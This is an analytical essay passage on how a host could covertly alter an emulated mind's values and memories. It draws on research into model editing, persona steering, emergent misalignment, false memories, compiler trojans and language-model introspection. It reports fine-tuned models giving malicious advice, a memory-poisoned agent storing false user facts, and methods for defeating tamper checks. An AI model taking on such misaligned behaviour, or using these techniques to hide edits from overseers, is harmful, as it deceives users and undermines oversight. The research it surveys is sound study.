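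Direct editing aims at a stored fact. Methods such as ROME, which Meng and colleagues published in 2022, treat part of the model as a lookup table. A grid of numbers W turns a pattern k, which stands for a subject such as the Eiffel Tower, into a pattern Wk, which carries what the model knows about the subject. To make the model place the tower in Rome, the editor works out a new pattern v\* and replaces W with

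W' = W + (v\* - Wk)uᵀ / (uᵀk)

Multiplying W' by k gives exactly v\*, so the edit always produces the intended output in that part of the model. The output for another subject, with pattern k', shifts by the same amount as the tower's output times (uᵀk')/(uᵀk). The editor chooses u to make this fraction small for typical subjects, but the outputs for subjects whose patterns resemble the tower's will still shift a little.

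This works for facts because each fact has a subject that the editor can look up. Loyalty to a company affects answers to thousands of questions that never mention the company, so there is no single k to edit.

Steering changes a model's activity as it runs, without changing its trained weights. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how to obtain a persona vector, a direction in that activity that corresponds to a character trait. A program starts from a plain description of the trait, averages the activity over answers that show it and over answers that don't, and subtracts the second average from the first. If h is the activity at some layer and v is the vector, steering replaces h with h + αv. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it. Steering requires access to the running model but no training.

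### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can change much more than the attacker intended. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and trained models on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions for each. Each of the eight datasets produced broad misalignment. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

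The effect also appeared when the training signal was only a score that rewarded wrong answers. Such a score carries little information, so the model probably already had something like a malicious character in it. Wang and colleagues found internal features that fit this idea. The most influential, which they called a toxic persona, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. On this account, it is easier to train a model to express one general trait more strongly than to train it to be bad at car repair alone. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) calls persona vectors gateway features, because shifting a model along one of them brings out a wide range of behaviour it had already learned.

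Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, arguing that the damage depends on the training data in an ordinary way. Before any training, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the harmful examples in the model's internal activity. Prompts that lay closer drew more evil answers after training, with an average correlation of -0.73 between distance and how evil the answers were, across 12 combinations of model and data. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content cut the misalignment by about half on average. Removing a "misalignment direction" taken from a model trained on bad code made a model trained on bad medical advice worse. If Li and colleagues are right, no single internal feature controls a model's character, but an attacker can roughly predict an edit's side effects before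 making it.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect sensitive to trivial features of the data. Much of the rapid improvement that misaligned models seemed to show after a few good examples depended on the length of the answers. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could move models back and forth between good and bad behaviour. An attacker who doesn't control for such details might attribute a change in behaviour to an edit when the formatting caused it.

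### Can an attacker contain the side effects?

Several teams have looked for ways to stop a trained behaviour from spreading beyond the topic it was trained on. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five models to give unsafe advice on one topic and measured how often they gave it on that topic and on others. After a standard statistical transformation, the two rates lay close to a straight line, which was roughly the same for different models. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the usual safeguards against overfitting mostly moved a model along this line, so when these changes reduced unsafe advice on other topics, it was usually only because the model had learned less of the target behaviour.

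Training only the last three layers gave a shallower line. For bad medical advice spreading to do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.37, against 0.63 for the first three layers. So once a model had learned the target behaviour well, training the later layers did less damage elsewhere. Training only later layers did not help with sycophancy, or excessive flattery. Models trained to flatter people about legal questions flattered them about as much on other topics, whichever layers were trained. That matters to anyone who wants a mind to favour its owner, because flattery is probably closer to that trait than bad medical advice is.

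Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different training schedules to produce a model that learned the narrow task but otherwise stayed well behaved. No schedule did clearly better than the rest. *Objective Matters* (2026) reports more success with harmless training on arithmetic problems, which began to shift a model's scores for dark personality traits only after several hundred thousand tokens (fragments of text). A penalty for departing from the original model's answers reduced the shift. An attacker could use the same penalty, but it preserves only the answers it covers.

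Steering has side effects too. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) studied a technique that adds a persona vector during fine-tuning, so that the model needn't learn the trait, and removes the vector afterwards. They used it against hallucination, meaning confident invention, in three models. In one of them, it changed the model's willingness to refuse far more than its tendency to hallucinate. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, while the hallucination score fell from above 96% to about 77%. Some of this may have undone damage from the fine-tuning data, which had weakened refusals. Even so, general tests of ability would not have revealed the change, since coherence barely changed and accuracy on a general-knowledge test moved by less than five points in every model.

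*PERSONA* (2026) adjusts a model's personality from moment to moment while preserving its scores for general knowledge and truthfulness. Those scores rule out some side effects, but Tang and colleagues found that a model's refusals can change while it keeps its knowledge.

Attempts to repair a model's values can also be imprecise. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a model whose rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7% after training on risky financial advice, while its honesty score fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering the model towards honesty raised that score to as much as 79.4%, well above its original level, but at best halved the rate of misaligned answers.

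An edit can backfire. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a model away from the bad persona during training raised broad misalignment from about 24% to 51%. They ran it on one fairly small model, once per condition, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Editing by trial and error

An attacker may not need to understand any of this. Dog breeders produced loyal animals long before anyone knew about genes, by keeping the puppies they liked. The cycle is faster with a digital mind. The host copies Ruth, edits the copy, runs it through staged situations, deletes it if anything looks wrong and starts again from the same checkpoint. An edit that backfires affects only that copy, and the host changes the real Ruth only after finding a version that passes.

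AI researchers already work by trial and error. To find which of 2.1 million internal features controlled misalignment, Wang and colleagues picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, steered the model with each, and kept the ten with the strongest effect. Mukherjee and colleagues found the advantage of later layers by trying layers one after another. An attacker can do better than random guessing, because some brain-simulation software, like the software for training AI, can calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect a chosen score.

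Whether the method yields precision depends partly on how many edits the attacker must try. Suppose one edit in ten makes Ruth favour the company, and each edit has a 95% chance of sparing any one of 100 other traits that people would notice. If these chances are independent, the share of edits that succeed completely is

0.1 × 0.95^100 ≈ 0.0006

or about one in 1,700. With 200 traits it is about one in 285,000.

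But the attacker doesn't have to start over after each try. An edit that has a 95% chance of sparing each of 200 traits damages ten of them on average. If the attacker can repair each in about 20 tries without disturbing anything else, all the repairs take only about 200 tries. The argument for precision depends on whether the attacker can repair one trait without changing others. The experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that the attacker often can't, because traits change together. If Ruth's loyalty to her clients and her love for her brother rest on the same general faithfulness, every attempt to restore one may bring back the other. The attacker would then need a kind of edit that changes one without the other, and repeating the wrong kind won't produce it.

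The other limit is what the attacker can measure. Large changes take few tests to detect. If the unedited Ruth sides with the company in half of all staged disputes and the edited one does so in 70%, about 90 disputes for each version will usually reveal the difference. A shift from 50% to 52% takes about 9,800 for each. Unlike a psychologist studying humans, the attacker can reduce these numbers by rewinding both versions to the same starting point, giving them exactly the same dispute, and counting only the cases where their answers differ.

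Rare side effects are more expensive to test for. To be 95% confident that an edited Ruth does something alarming in fewer than one situation in 10,000, the attacker needs about 30,000 tests with no alarming behavior. At ten minutes each, the tests would take 5,000 hours, or about two days with 100 copies running at once. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier, they would cost $10,000, which a finalist could afford. Most bad edits would fail long before the last test.

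A person or a model must also judge the results, and a noisy judge lets bad edits through. Li and colleagues had a language model score how evil the answers were, and its scores correlated at only about 0.6 with a human's ratings of 200 answers. If 1% of 1,700 bad candidates pass by chance, the attacker is left with 17 of them alongside the one good edit. A second round with new questions would remove nearly all of these if the errors were random, but not if the judge consistently misses the same flaw. The same edit sometimes raised the score on one of Tang and colleagues' three safety tests and lowered it on another, so an attacker who relied on a single test could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

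An attacker who wants to change one value and leave everything else intact would find "everything else" the hardest part to specify. Linssen and Koene propose judging emulations by a broad set of tests of skills and behaviour, but concede that an overall measure of fidelity is difficult to define, and the attacker would need such a measure too. A list of 100 traits doesn't include the private joke that Ruth's brother will make next Sunday. Long-term goals are even harder to check. The attacker can test responses to a staged bribe or company takeover in an afternoon, but learning whether a new loyalty survives ten years of ordinary life would require simulating roughly ten years.

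Many attackers could manage with less precision. A thief who wants an hour of translation from a stolen copy of Ruth doesn't care how she feels about her brother, and can delete her before the side effects matter. But a company that wants to replace the Ruth who calls her brother every week needs an edit that he won't notice, even though he has known her all her life.

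## What do experiments on human memory show about noticing a false memory?

Ruth might notice an edit before her brother does, if the new memory or value felt wrong to her. Nobody can test this on an emulation, but for decades psychologists have used suggestion to give healthy volunteers false memories and recorded how many objected. In most of these experiments, a minority come to remember something that never happened, and others come to believe it happened without remembering it. The size of the minority depends heavily on how researchers count false memories.

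### Recall as reconstruction

When people recall an event, such as a childhood holiday, they rebuild it from fragments, general knowledge of what such events are like, and whatever they have since heard or seen about it. They then have to judge where each piece came from. *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* (Drouin, Ross and Cornelius, 2025), a review for expert witnesses, describes a theory in which a person adopts a false memory in three steps. The person accepts that the event could have happened, builds a picture or story of it, and mistakes that for something they lived through.

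The same thing can happen to details of a recent event. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) describes an experiment in which Mattea Sim and colleagues showed 331 people an animated video of a car turning at a junction and hitting a pedestrian. One or two days later, the participants read a summary of the video and took a test of their memory of the video itself. Those who read an accurate summary got the key details right 83.6% of the time, compared with 44.8% for those who read a misleading one. It made no difference whether the researchers said an AI or a person had written the summary.

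### Lost in the mall

Giving someone a memory of an entire event is harder. In 1995 Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell tried it with 24 people. A parent or older sibling of each participant supplied three true stories from early childhood and confirmed that the participant had never been lost in a shopping mall at about the age of five. The researchers then used details from the relative, such as the name of the shop, to write a fourth story in which the child was lost in a mall for a long time, cried, and got back to the family with the help of an elderly woman. Participants read all four stories, wrote down what they remembered of each, and described them again in two interviews over the following weeks. About 25% came to remember the false event at least partly.

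Gillian Murphy and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 123 people and a clearer scoring scheme. This time the scorers found a false memory in 35% of participants, but the participants' own answers were quite different. The rate therefore varies widely depending on what one counts as a false memory.

| What counts as success | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| The participant says they remember the event, or at least believe it happened | 66% |
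| Scorers find a full or partial memory in what the participant said | 35% |
| The participant says they remember the event | 14% |
| Scorers find a full memory | 8% |
| A later recount by Bernice Andrews and Chris Brewin, at its strictest | perhaps 4% |

Andrews and Brewin reread the transcripts of the 43 people with a supposed false memory and looked for six core details of the planted story, such as crying or the elderly woman. On average, these people recalled about one and a half of the six. Even among those with a "full" memory, 20% did not clearly recall being lost. About half described a similar but different event that may really have happened to them, such as getting lost somewhere else. If a mother had forgotten that her child once wandered off, the experiment would count the child's true memory as a false one.

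Defenders of the original count replied that real memories also contain mistakes and borrowed details, so a false memory doesn't become true because it includes a piece of real life. They also objected to the list of six details, because one was the child's age, which nobody with a full memory mentioned, and because a simple count gives the name of the mall as much weight as the fact of being lost. Both replies are reasonable, but some participants may still really have been lost. Experiments with less ordinary events are less open to this problem. In one, Kimberley Wade and colleagues pasted childhood photographs of 20 students into a picture of a hot air balloon ride, and after three interviews half the students had at least a partial memory of the flight.

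In 2017, Alan Scoboria and colleagues rescored 423 reports from eight such experiments with one scheme to estimate how often people form false memories. They found false memories in 30.4% of cases, and in another 23% the person accepted the event without remembering it, according to *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024). *False memories in forensic psychology* divides the 30.4% into 22% with a robust memory and 8.5% with a partial one. The rate rose to 46.1% when the researchers included details from the person's own life, asked them to imagine the event, and did not show them a photograph of it.

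Brewin and Andrews had reached a lower figure a year earlier. Their review, *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, found that 47% of participants had some recollection of the false event but only 15% had a full memory of it. Nash, Wade and colleagues (2016) replied in *Misrepresentations and Flawed Logic About the Prevalence of False Memories* that 15% is too low and that no experiment so far can give an upper limit. Researchers usually stop after two or three short, friendly interviews, and false memories become more common and more detailed with each interview. Ruth's host could continue past three interviews and take the personal details straight from her memory.

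The volunteers had some clues that the memory was false. In both mall experiments, they rated it as less clear than their true memories and described it in fewer words. Other people had more trouble judging the accounts. When Murphy and colleagues gave 1,006 mock jurors transcripts about the false event, the jurors thought the speaker was describing a memory 39% of the time, far more often than the speakers themselves did.

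### Invented crimes

In 2015 Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter reported that people can also form false memories of events more shocking and less common than being lost in a shop as a child. They interviewed 60 students three times, about a week apart, about one true event from their early teens and one false one. For some students the false event was a crime (theft, assault, or assault with a weapon) that had brought them into contact with the police. The interviewers used methods known to produce false confessions. They hinted that they knew more than they were saying, left long silences, and had the students picture the scene. By the third interview, 70% of the students in the crime group had apparently developed a detailed memory of the crime.

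That is more than twice the rate in the pooled analysis, and most of the difference comes from the scoring. Wade, Maryanne Garry and Kathy Pezdek pointed out that Shaw and Porter had not separated people who remembered the crime from people who merely accepted that they must have committed it and speculated about how. They rescored the same interviews with two established schemes and found false memories in 26% and 30% of the students. Untrained readers, asked whether each student actually remembered the crime, judged that about 30% did.

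The distinction between remembering an event and believing it happened may matter less to an attacker than to a psychologist. *Unringing the bell* (Greene, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) cites strong evidence that people act on what they believe happened, whether or not they remember it. It also mentions studies in which people who came to believe that a food had once made them ill became less willing to eat it. To make Ruth distrust a client, the host may only need to convince her that he once cheated her.

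Her brother might not be able to tell that the memory is false from watching her talk about it. In *Do False Memories Look Real?*, Shaw (2020) showed 124 people two videos of the same student, one recalling a true event and one a false event from the earlier experiment. They classified 61% of the false memories correctly, and 53% of the false memories of crimes, which Shaw judged to be no better than chance. In a second study, people who could hear the student but not see them recognised only 32% of the false memories. These participants were strangers, though, and a brother who had been there would know that the event never happened.

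### Chatbots and edited pictures

Older experiments needed a trained interviewer for each participant, but newer ones use software instead. Chan and colleagues showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery and divided them into four groups. One group answered no misleading questions. The others answered 25 questions, five of which contained a false detail. For instance, one question asked about a camera near the spot where the robbers parked, although the robbers had come on foot. One of these three groups filled in a form, another answered a chatbot that read out the same questions, and the last talked to a language model that the researchers had told to agree with participants' answers and elaborate on them.

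| Group | False memories straight away | After a week |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Language model | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The percentages are shares of the five false details. The first row shows that people make such mistakes even without being questioned, and make more as time passes, so the gap between the language model group and the group that wasn't questioned shrank from about 26 percentage points to 16 in a week. The language model also made people more confident in their false memories. Their confidence in these averaged 1.02, about twice that of the group without misleading questions. They were still much more confident in their true memories, at 2.26, even after the model had praised them for getting the false details right.

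Misleading conversations seem to plant false memories more effectively than misleading texts. *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 180 people in which discussing an article with a misleading chatbot produced more false memories than reading a misleading summary of it. The researchers tested memory only immediately afterwards, and the article had no personal importance for the readers, as PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* notes.

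Edited pictures can also create false memories. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) had 200 people look through 24 photographs for two minutes, play Pac-Man for two minutes, and then view a second set. For some participants, an AI had changed 12 of the pictures, for example by adding a military vehicle to a street or altering a bride's expression. All then answered questions about the originals. On those 12 pictures, people who had seen the unedited set twice gave a false answer 19% of the time. This rose to 31% for those who saw the edited pictures and 39% for those who saw the edited pictures turned into short videos. The second set was labelled as AI-enhanced, so participants had some warning, though they didn't know what had changed.

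In all these experiments the attacker controls only what the victim sees and hears. An attacker could try every one of these methods on Ruth by choosing her video calls and the pictures in her album, without access to her stored state.

### Defending a choice one never made

People can also fail to notice when they are misled about their own choices. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After each choice the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and sometimes asked for reasons. Three times, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Some then explained their choice by pointing to features that only the wrong face had, as *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness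 in Adolescents and Children* describes. According to *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, the researchers found no significant difference in how certain, specific or emotional people's reasons were for real and swapped choices.

This is called choice blindness. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* recounts later experiments that found it with consumer products, moral questions and people's reports of their own symptoms. It can also have lasting effects. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* cites studies in which accepting a false answer changed people's later preferences, political attitudes and voting intentions.

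Ruth's host wants to change what she prefers, so choice blindness is a closer parallel than a false childhood memory. If the host altered her record of a dispute to show her siding with the company, she might accept it and give a sensible explanation for her choice. That explanation would not be evidence that she had ever held the preference. But most participants in these experiments had only just formed a mild preference between two strangers' faces. The experiments don't show how often someone would fail to notice a swap between her brother's face and a stranger's, or between two positions she had defended for years.

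People may also notice more than they say. In the original experiment, the share of undetected swaps fell from 87% to 70% once suspicions that participants reported only afterwards were counted. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports evidence from pupil size and behaviour that people register some swaps without mentioning them. A friend who asked Ruth only whether anything was wrong could miss such signs.

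### Does recalling a memory make it editable?

Suggestion adds new material to a memory, while other research has tried to weaken the memory itself. To store a new memory for the long term, the brain must make new proteins, after which the memory is fairly stable. According to the reconsolidation hypothesis, recalling the memory makes it unstable again for a few hours, and the brain must then store it a second time. Interfering during those hours could change or weaken it.

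The best-known evidence comes from an experiment by Karim Nader, Glenn Schafe and Joseph LeDoux in 2000. They taught rats to fear a tone by pairing it with a shock, later reminded them of it, and soon after gave them a drug that blocks protein production. *The surprising subtleties of changing fear memory* reports that the rats were still afraid four hours after the reminder, but much less afraid after 24 hours. If the experimenters waited six hours after the reminder to give the drug, it had no effect. This timing fits the hypothesis well, since a drug that just damaged the memory should have worked at six hours too.

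That drug isn't safe for people, so in 2009 Merel Kindt and colleagues used propranolol, a common heart medicine that blocks some effects of adrenaline. Their volunteers had learned to expect a shock when they saw a certain picture. After taking propranolol and being reminded of the picture, they no longer startled at it, but they still knew that it had come with shocks. Separating feeling from fact in this way would be useful to an attacker. If Ruth remembered every fact about a betrayal but no longer felt anything about it, she would have no gap in her memory to notice.

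The finding has not been replicated reliably. Kindt's own laboratory reported a failure in 2014, in *Noradrenergic Blockade of Memory Reconsolidation*, and another in 2017, in *In Search for Boundary Conditions of Reconsolidation*. The 2017 result is hard to interpret because the volunteers had learned the fear only weakly. A different group tried in 2016, and *Modification of Fear Memory by Pharmacological and Behavioural Interventions during Reconsolidation* reports that propranolol did not erase any fear of the picture people had been reminded of. Those who took the drug feared that picture less than another that had also come with shocks, but a comparison with people on a placebo showed that this was because their fear of the other picture was stronger.

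Kindt's group suspects that a reminder opens a memory to change only if it contains a surprise, such as a shock that fails to come, and the surprise is the right size. Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues (2022), in *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation*, tested this by giving volunteers no surprise, one surprise or several before the drug. An earlier study from the same laboratory had found an effect with a single surprise. The 2022 study found none, but it is not conclusive because there were problems with the comparison between the groups.

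Researchers cannot directly observe whether a human memory has become unstable, so whenever the drug fails they can say that the reminder was the wrong kind. That may be true, but an explanation available for every failure gives the theory little support until someone can predict which reminders will work. Some clinical results are more encouraging. *Verbal manipulations of learning expectancy do not enhance reconsolidation* cites a trial in which trauma patients who took propranolol after recalling the event had weaker bodily reactions to it a week later than patients on a placebo.

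Ruth's host would not need any of this to work, since it can write to her state whether or not she has just recalled the memory. If reconsolidation is real and her emulation reproduces it, the host would only gain one more method.

### Reversing a false memory

False memories can also fade, sometimes after only an explanation of how they arise. In 2021, Aileen Oeberst and colleagues gave volunteers false childhood memories and then tried to remove them. As Greene and colleagues describe it, the volunteers' parents helped invent plausible events, such as running away or having an accident, and the volunteers went through three interviews. Some interviewers were merely friendly, while others pushed hard, praising each new detail and telling people to try harder to remember. At the end of the third interview, the researchers explained that what feels like a memory can come from a photograph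 or a family story, and that people rebuild their memories each time they recall them and can build false ones. The researchers had not yet said which events were invented.

General knowledge about memory, without any evidence about the particular event, was enough to undo more than half of the false memories that pushy interviews had produced. The share of people with a false memory fell from 56% to 23% in the group given pushy interviews, and from 27% to 15% in the group given friendly ones. The effect on belief was smaller, and about 60% of the people given pushy interviews still accepted that the event had happened. A year later, after the researchers had told them the truth, about a quarter still accepted or remembered it.

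Telling people directly that an event was invented greatly reduces belief in it, but some people still remember it. Greene and colleagues studied this with the 123 participants in the new mall experiment. Before the participants learned the truth, 14% said they remembered being lost and another 52% believed it had happened. Immediately afterwards, 11% still remembered it and only 7% believed it. In a survey three days later, 6% remembered it and 8% believed it. People with more vivid false memories were more likely to keep them.

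Most of those who kept the memory after learning the truth no longer believed it. The psychologist Jean Piaget had such a memory of his nanny fighting off a kidnapper when he was a small child, and he could still picture it after she admitted that she had made the story up. Clark, Nash and colleagues (2012), in *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events*, produced such memories by showing people doctored videos of themselves performing actions they had never performed, then revealing the trick. The belief mostly went away, but something like a memory of the actions stayed. If Ruth learned that the host had given her a false memory of a client cheating her, she might stop acting on it but still see the scene whenever she heard his name.

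### From suggestion to direct editing

The new mall experiment gives a rough measure of how much the feeling of remembering is worth as evidence. Participants said they remembered 75% of the true events and 14% of the false ones, so a memory was about 5.4 times as likely to turn up for a true event as for a false one. Suppose Ruth knows that half of a set of events are inventions, planted by suggestion of the same strength. If she remembers one of them, the chance that it is real is

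0.75 / (0.75 + 0.14) ≈ 84%

That is useful, though not enough to convict someone. But the calculation depends on suggestion failing most of the time. If a host could write memories directly, and well enough that Ruth remembered every invented event, the 0.14 would become 1. The chance that a remembered event is real would then be about 43%, slightly less than before she consulted her memory.

Ruth also can't count on being in the majority who resist suggestion, since the host can rewind her and try again. We can't tell from the experiments how often a fresh attempt on the same person would succeed, because nobody can return a volunteer to the state they were in before the first interview.

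Volunteers in the study by Oeberst and colleagues could think back to their interviews and see where a memory might have come from. Direct editing also removes that clue, because if the host wrote a memory overnight, there would be no suspicious conversation to recall.

In other ways, a direct edit could be easier to notice than a suggestion. A volunteer who comes to remember being lost builds the scene from shops they really visited and people they really knew, so it fits the rest of their past. A scene that someone else writes into a mind might not fit that mind's other memories. For example, Ruth might be given a memory of quarrelling with her brother at a wedding but still remember that he was abroad that summer.

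An experiment with an AI agent suggests that such mismatches matter. The agent in *Can an LLM dream?* (2026) keeps its memories as written notes, and the researchers corrupted the conversations it used to make them. When they mixed in random passages, including some from *Moby-Dick*, the agent's notes from one run contained 112 warnings about corrupted content and no lines from the novel. When they replaced true details about a user with plausible false ones, the agent stored the false details as fact and later used them in its answers.

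## Can a mind tell from the inside that it has been altered?

Ruth can't be certain from the inside that nobody has altered her, because the host may also have altered whatever she uses to check. Suppose she memorises the hash of her code and fixed parameters. Every morning a small program in her emulation recomputes the hash, and she compares the result with the one she remembers. If the host changes a parameter overnight and does nothing else, the two won't match. But the host could keep her from finding out in several ways:

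- It could write the new hash over the one in her memory.
- It could change the program so that it always gives the old hash.
- It could keep the original parameters in a separate file and have the program read that file.
- It could edit Ruth so that she sees the mismatch and thinks nothing of it.

A digital mind could add a second program to check the one that looks for tampering, but the host running the mind can edit both. The mind's verdict depends only on its code, its state and what the host lets it see. A host that controls all three can choose a combination that includes the edit and still leads the mind to conclude that nothing has changed. More checks make such a combination harder to find, but not impossible.

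Ordinary software has the same weakness. Some programs try to detect tampering by computing a checksum, similar to a hash, of their own code. In 2005 Glenn Wurster, Paul van Oorschot and Anil Somayaji found a general way to defeat this. A processor fetches a program's instructions from memory to run them, but a program that checks itself reads the same memory as data. Their attack modified the operating system to send the two kinds of request to different places, so the processor ran the altered code while the program checked an untouched copy.

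Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a subtler attack in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". It uses a compiler, the program that translates human-readable source code into machine code that a processor can run.

1. Thompson changed a compiler's source code so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password.
2. He added a rule that whenever the compiler compiled a new version of itself, it put both changes into the result.
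3. He compiled this version once and then restored the original, honest source code.

From then on, anyone who compiled the clean source with the corrupted compiler got another corrupted compiler, and could never find the problem by reading the source. Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you did not entirely create yourself, and Ruth created none of hers. Even if her maker published her source code and experts found it flawless, the machine code that runs her could still contain a change.

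### Using memory to check memory

Philosophers considered this problem long before computers existed. In 1921 Bertrand Russell pointed out that the world could have come into existence five minutes ago, complete with people who remember a past that never happened. Their memories could not refute this, and neither could old newspapers or fossils, which would have appeared at the same moment.

Ruth might argue that her memory is reliable because it has nearly always been right when she checked, but she relies on memory to know how those checks turned out. William Alston called this epistemic circularity, which means relying on a source of belief to show that the same source is reliable. Alston noted that such an argument doesn't include its conclusion among its premises, and thought it could justify a belief if the source really is reliable. But a fortune-teller could defend a crystal ball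 in the same way, by looking into it to see how often it has been right. An edited Ruth could find the argument about memory just as convincing as an unedited Ruth would.

Most people can ignore Russell's hypothesis because they have no reason to think it is true. Ruth has more reason to worry, since her host has access to her memories and may have a motive to change them. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that it has altered her, and her morning check always passes if it hasn't. If the host would defeat the check every time, a pass tells her nothing and the chance stays at 10%. If it would defeat the check only half the time, a pass lowers the chance to

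(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 5.3%

How much a self-check is worth therefore depends on how thorough she expects the attacker to be.

### Incomplete edits and outside records

The host may not be thorough. A deleted memory, like an invented one, can clash with the rest of Ruth's past, as when she forgets a quarrel with a client but remembers apologising for it. The host also can't defeat her checks unless it knows about them. A failed check is therefore much stronger evidence of tampering than a passed check is of no tampering, although a botched software update could also cause a mismatch.

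A record that the host can't reach is better still. If Ruth's brother wrote down her account of the quarrel at the time, the host can change her memory but not his notebook. He can't rely on reading it to her over a video call, because the host controls what she hears. But he can compare his notes with what she says now, so he may learn of the edit even if she doesn't. To check her code as well, he would need trustworthy evidence of what the distant computer is running, such as a statement signed by its hardware.

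David A. Wheeler used an independent comparison to catch Thompson's attack. His method, diverse double-compiling, which he published in 2005 and developed in a 2009 dissertation, uses another compiler from a different source:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the independent compiler. The resulting machine code looks different from the suspect compiler's, because the two compilers translate in different ways, but it should behave identically.
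2. Use this result to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the output, bit by bit, with the suspect compiler's machine code.

If the suspect compiler hasn't been tampered with, the two files should be the same, because two programs that behave identically have compiled the same source. If it contains Thompson's trick, its machine code includes instructions that the independent route didn't produce. Wheeler detected a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler this way, and applied the method to the widely used compiler GCC. The independent compiler can have flaws, as long as it doesn't contain a matching trick. The method requires compilers that always produce the same output from the same input, and a match shows only that the machine code corresponds to the source. If someone has put a secret password in the source, it will be in both files.

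This test could check Ruth's code, but not her memories or values, because nobody has source code for them. The nearest equivalent would be for another company to run last month's checkpoint on a complete record of everything she has seen and heard since, then check that the result matches her present state. That would take as much computing as running her for a month, and it would create another Ruth.

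Comparison also works for language models. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), an intact model with 27 billion parameters examined a damaged copy of itself. The researchers had overwritten eight rows of numbers in the copy with random numbers 200 times the usual size, after which it solved none of the test problems. They told the intact model only that some values were corrupt. It located the damage and wrote replacement values without seeing the originals, and the repaired copy solved 33% of a set of new maths problems. Three smaller models failed the same test. The damaged copy could hardly have repaired itself, and even an intact copy would probably have more trouble finding a small, disguised change than damage this large.

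### Do language models notice an injected thought?

A mind might also notice an edit because something seems odd, even without a check designed to detect edits. Researchers have tested this by steering language models with patterns that represent particular concepts.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told several of Anthropic's Claude models that a researcher could inject thoughts into them, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. Lindsey made the pattern for a word such as "dust" by subtraction, much as researchers make a persona vector. A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, named the right concept, and reported the injection before using the word.

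Several teams have since varied the experiment. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) injected a concept only while the model processed an earlier part of the conversation, and ended the injection before asking about it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for the parts of a model that produce the answer. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) trained seven models to detect injections of 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave three models a text with ten marked positions, injected a concept at one position or at none, and asked the model to give the position or answer "none".

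| Experiment | Model | Success when there was an injection | False alarms when there was none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | about 20% | 0 in 100 trials |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, plain question | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| The same, after a text arguing that AI can introspect | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 39.9% | 0.8% |
| Macar and colleagues, ordinary model | Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 0% |
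| The same, with its tendency to refuse removed | Gemma 3 27B | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Fonseca Rivera and Africa, best trained model | Qwen 2.5 32B | 95.5% | 0% |
| The same, worst trained model | Llama 3 8B | 43.3% | 0% |
| Zou and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | 54% | 11% |
| The same | Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 37% |
| The same | Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 12% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. Lindsey counted a report only if it identified the right concept, and Zou and colleagues only if it identified the right position, while the others counted any report of an injection. Zou and colleagues also used only the concepts that the models had located best in earlier trials. Still, every untrained model missed a large share of the injections. The two most capable models in Lindsey's experiments did best, so newer models may do better.

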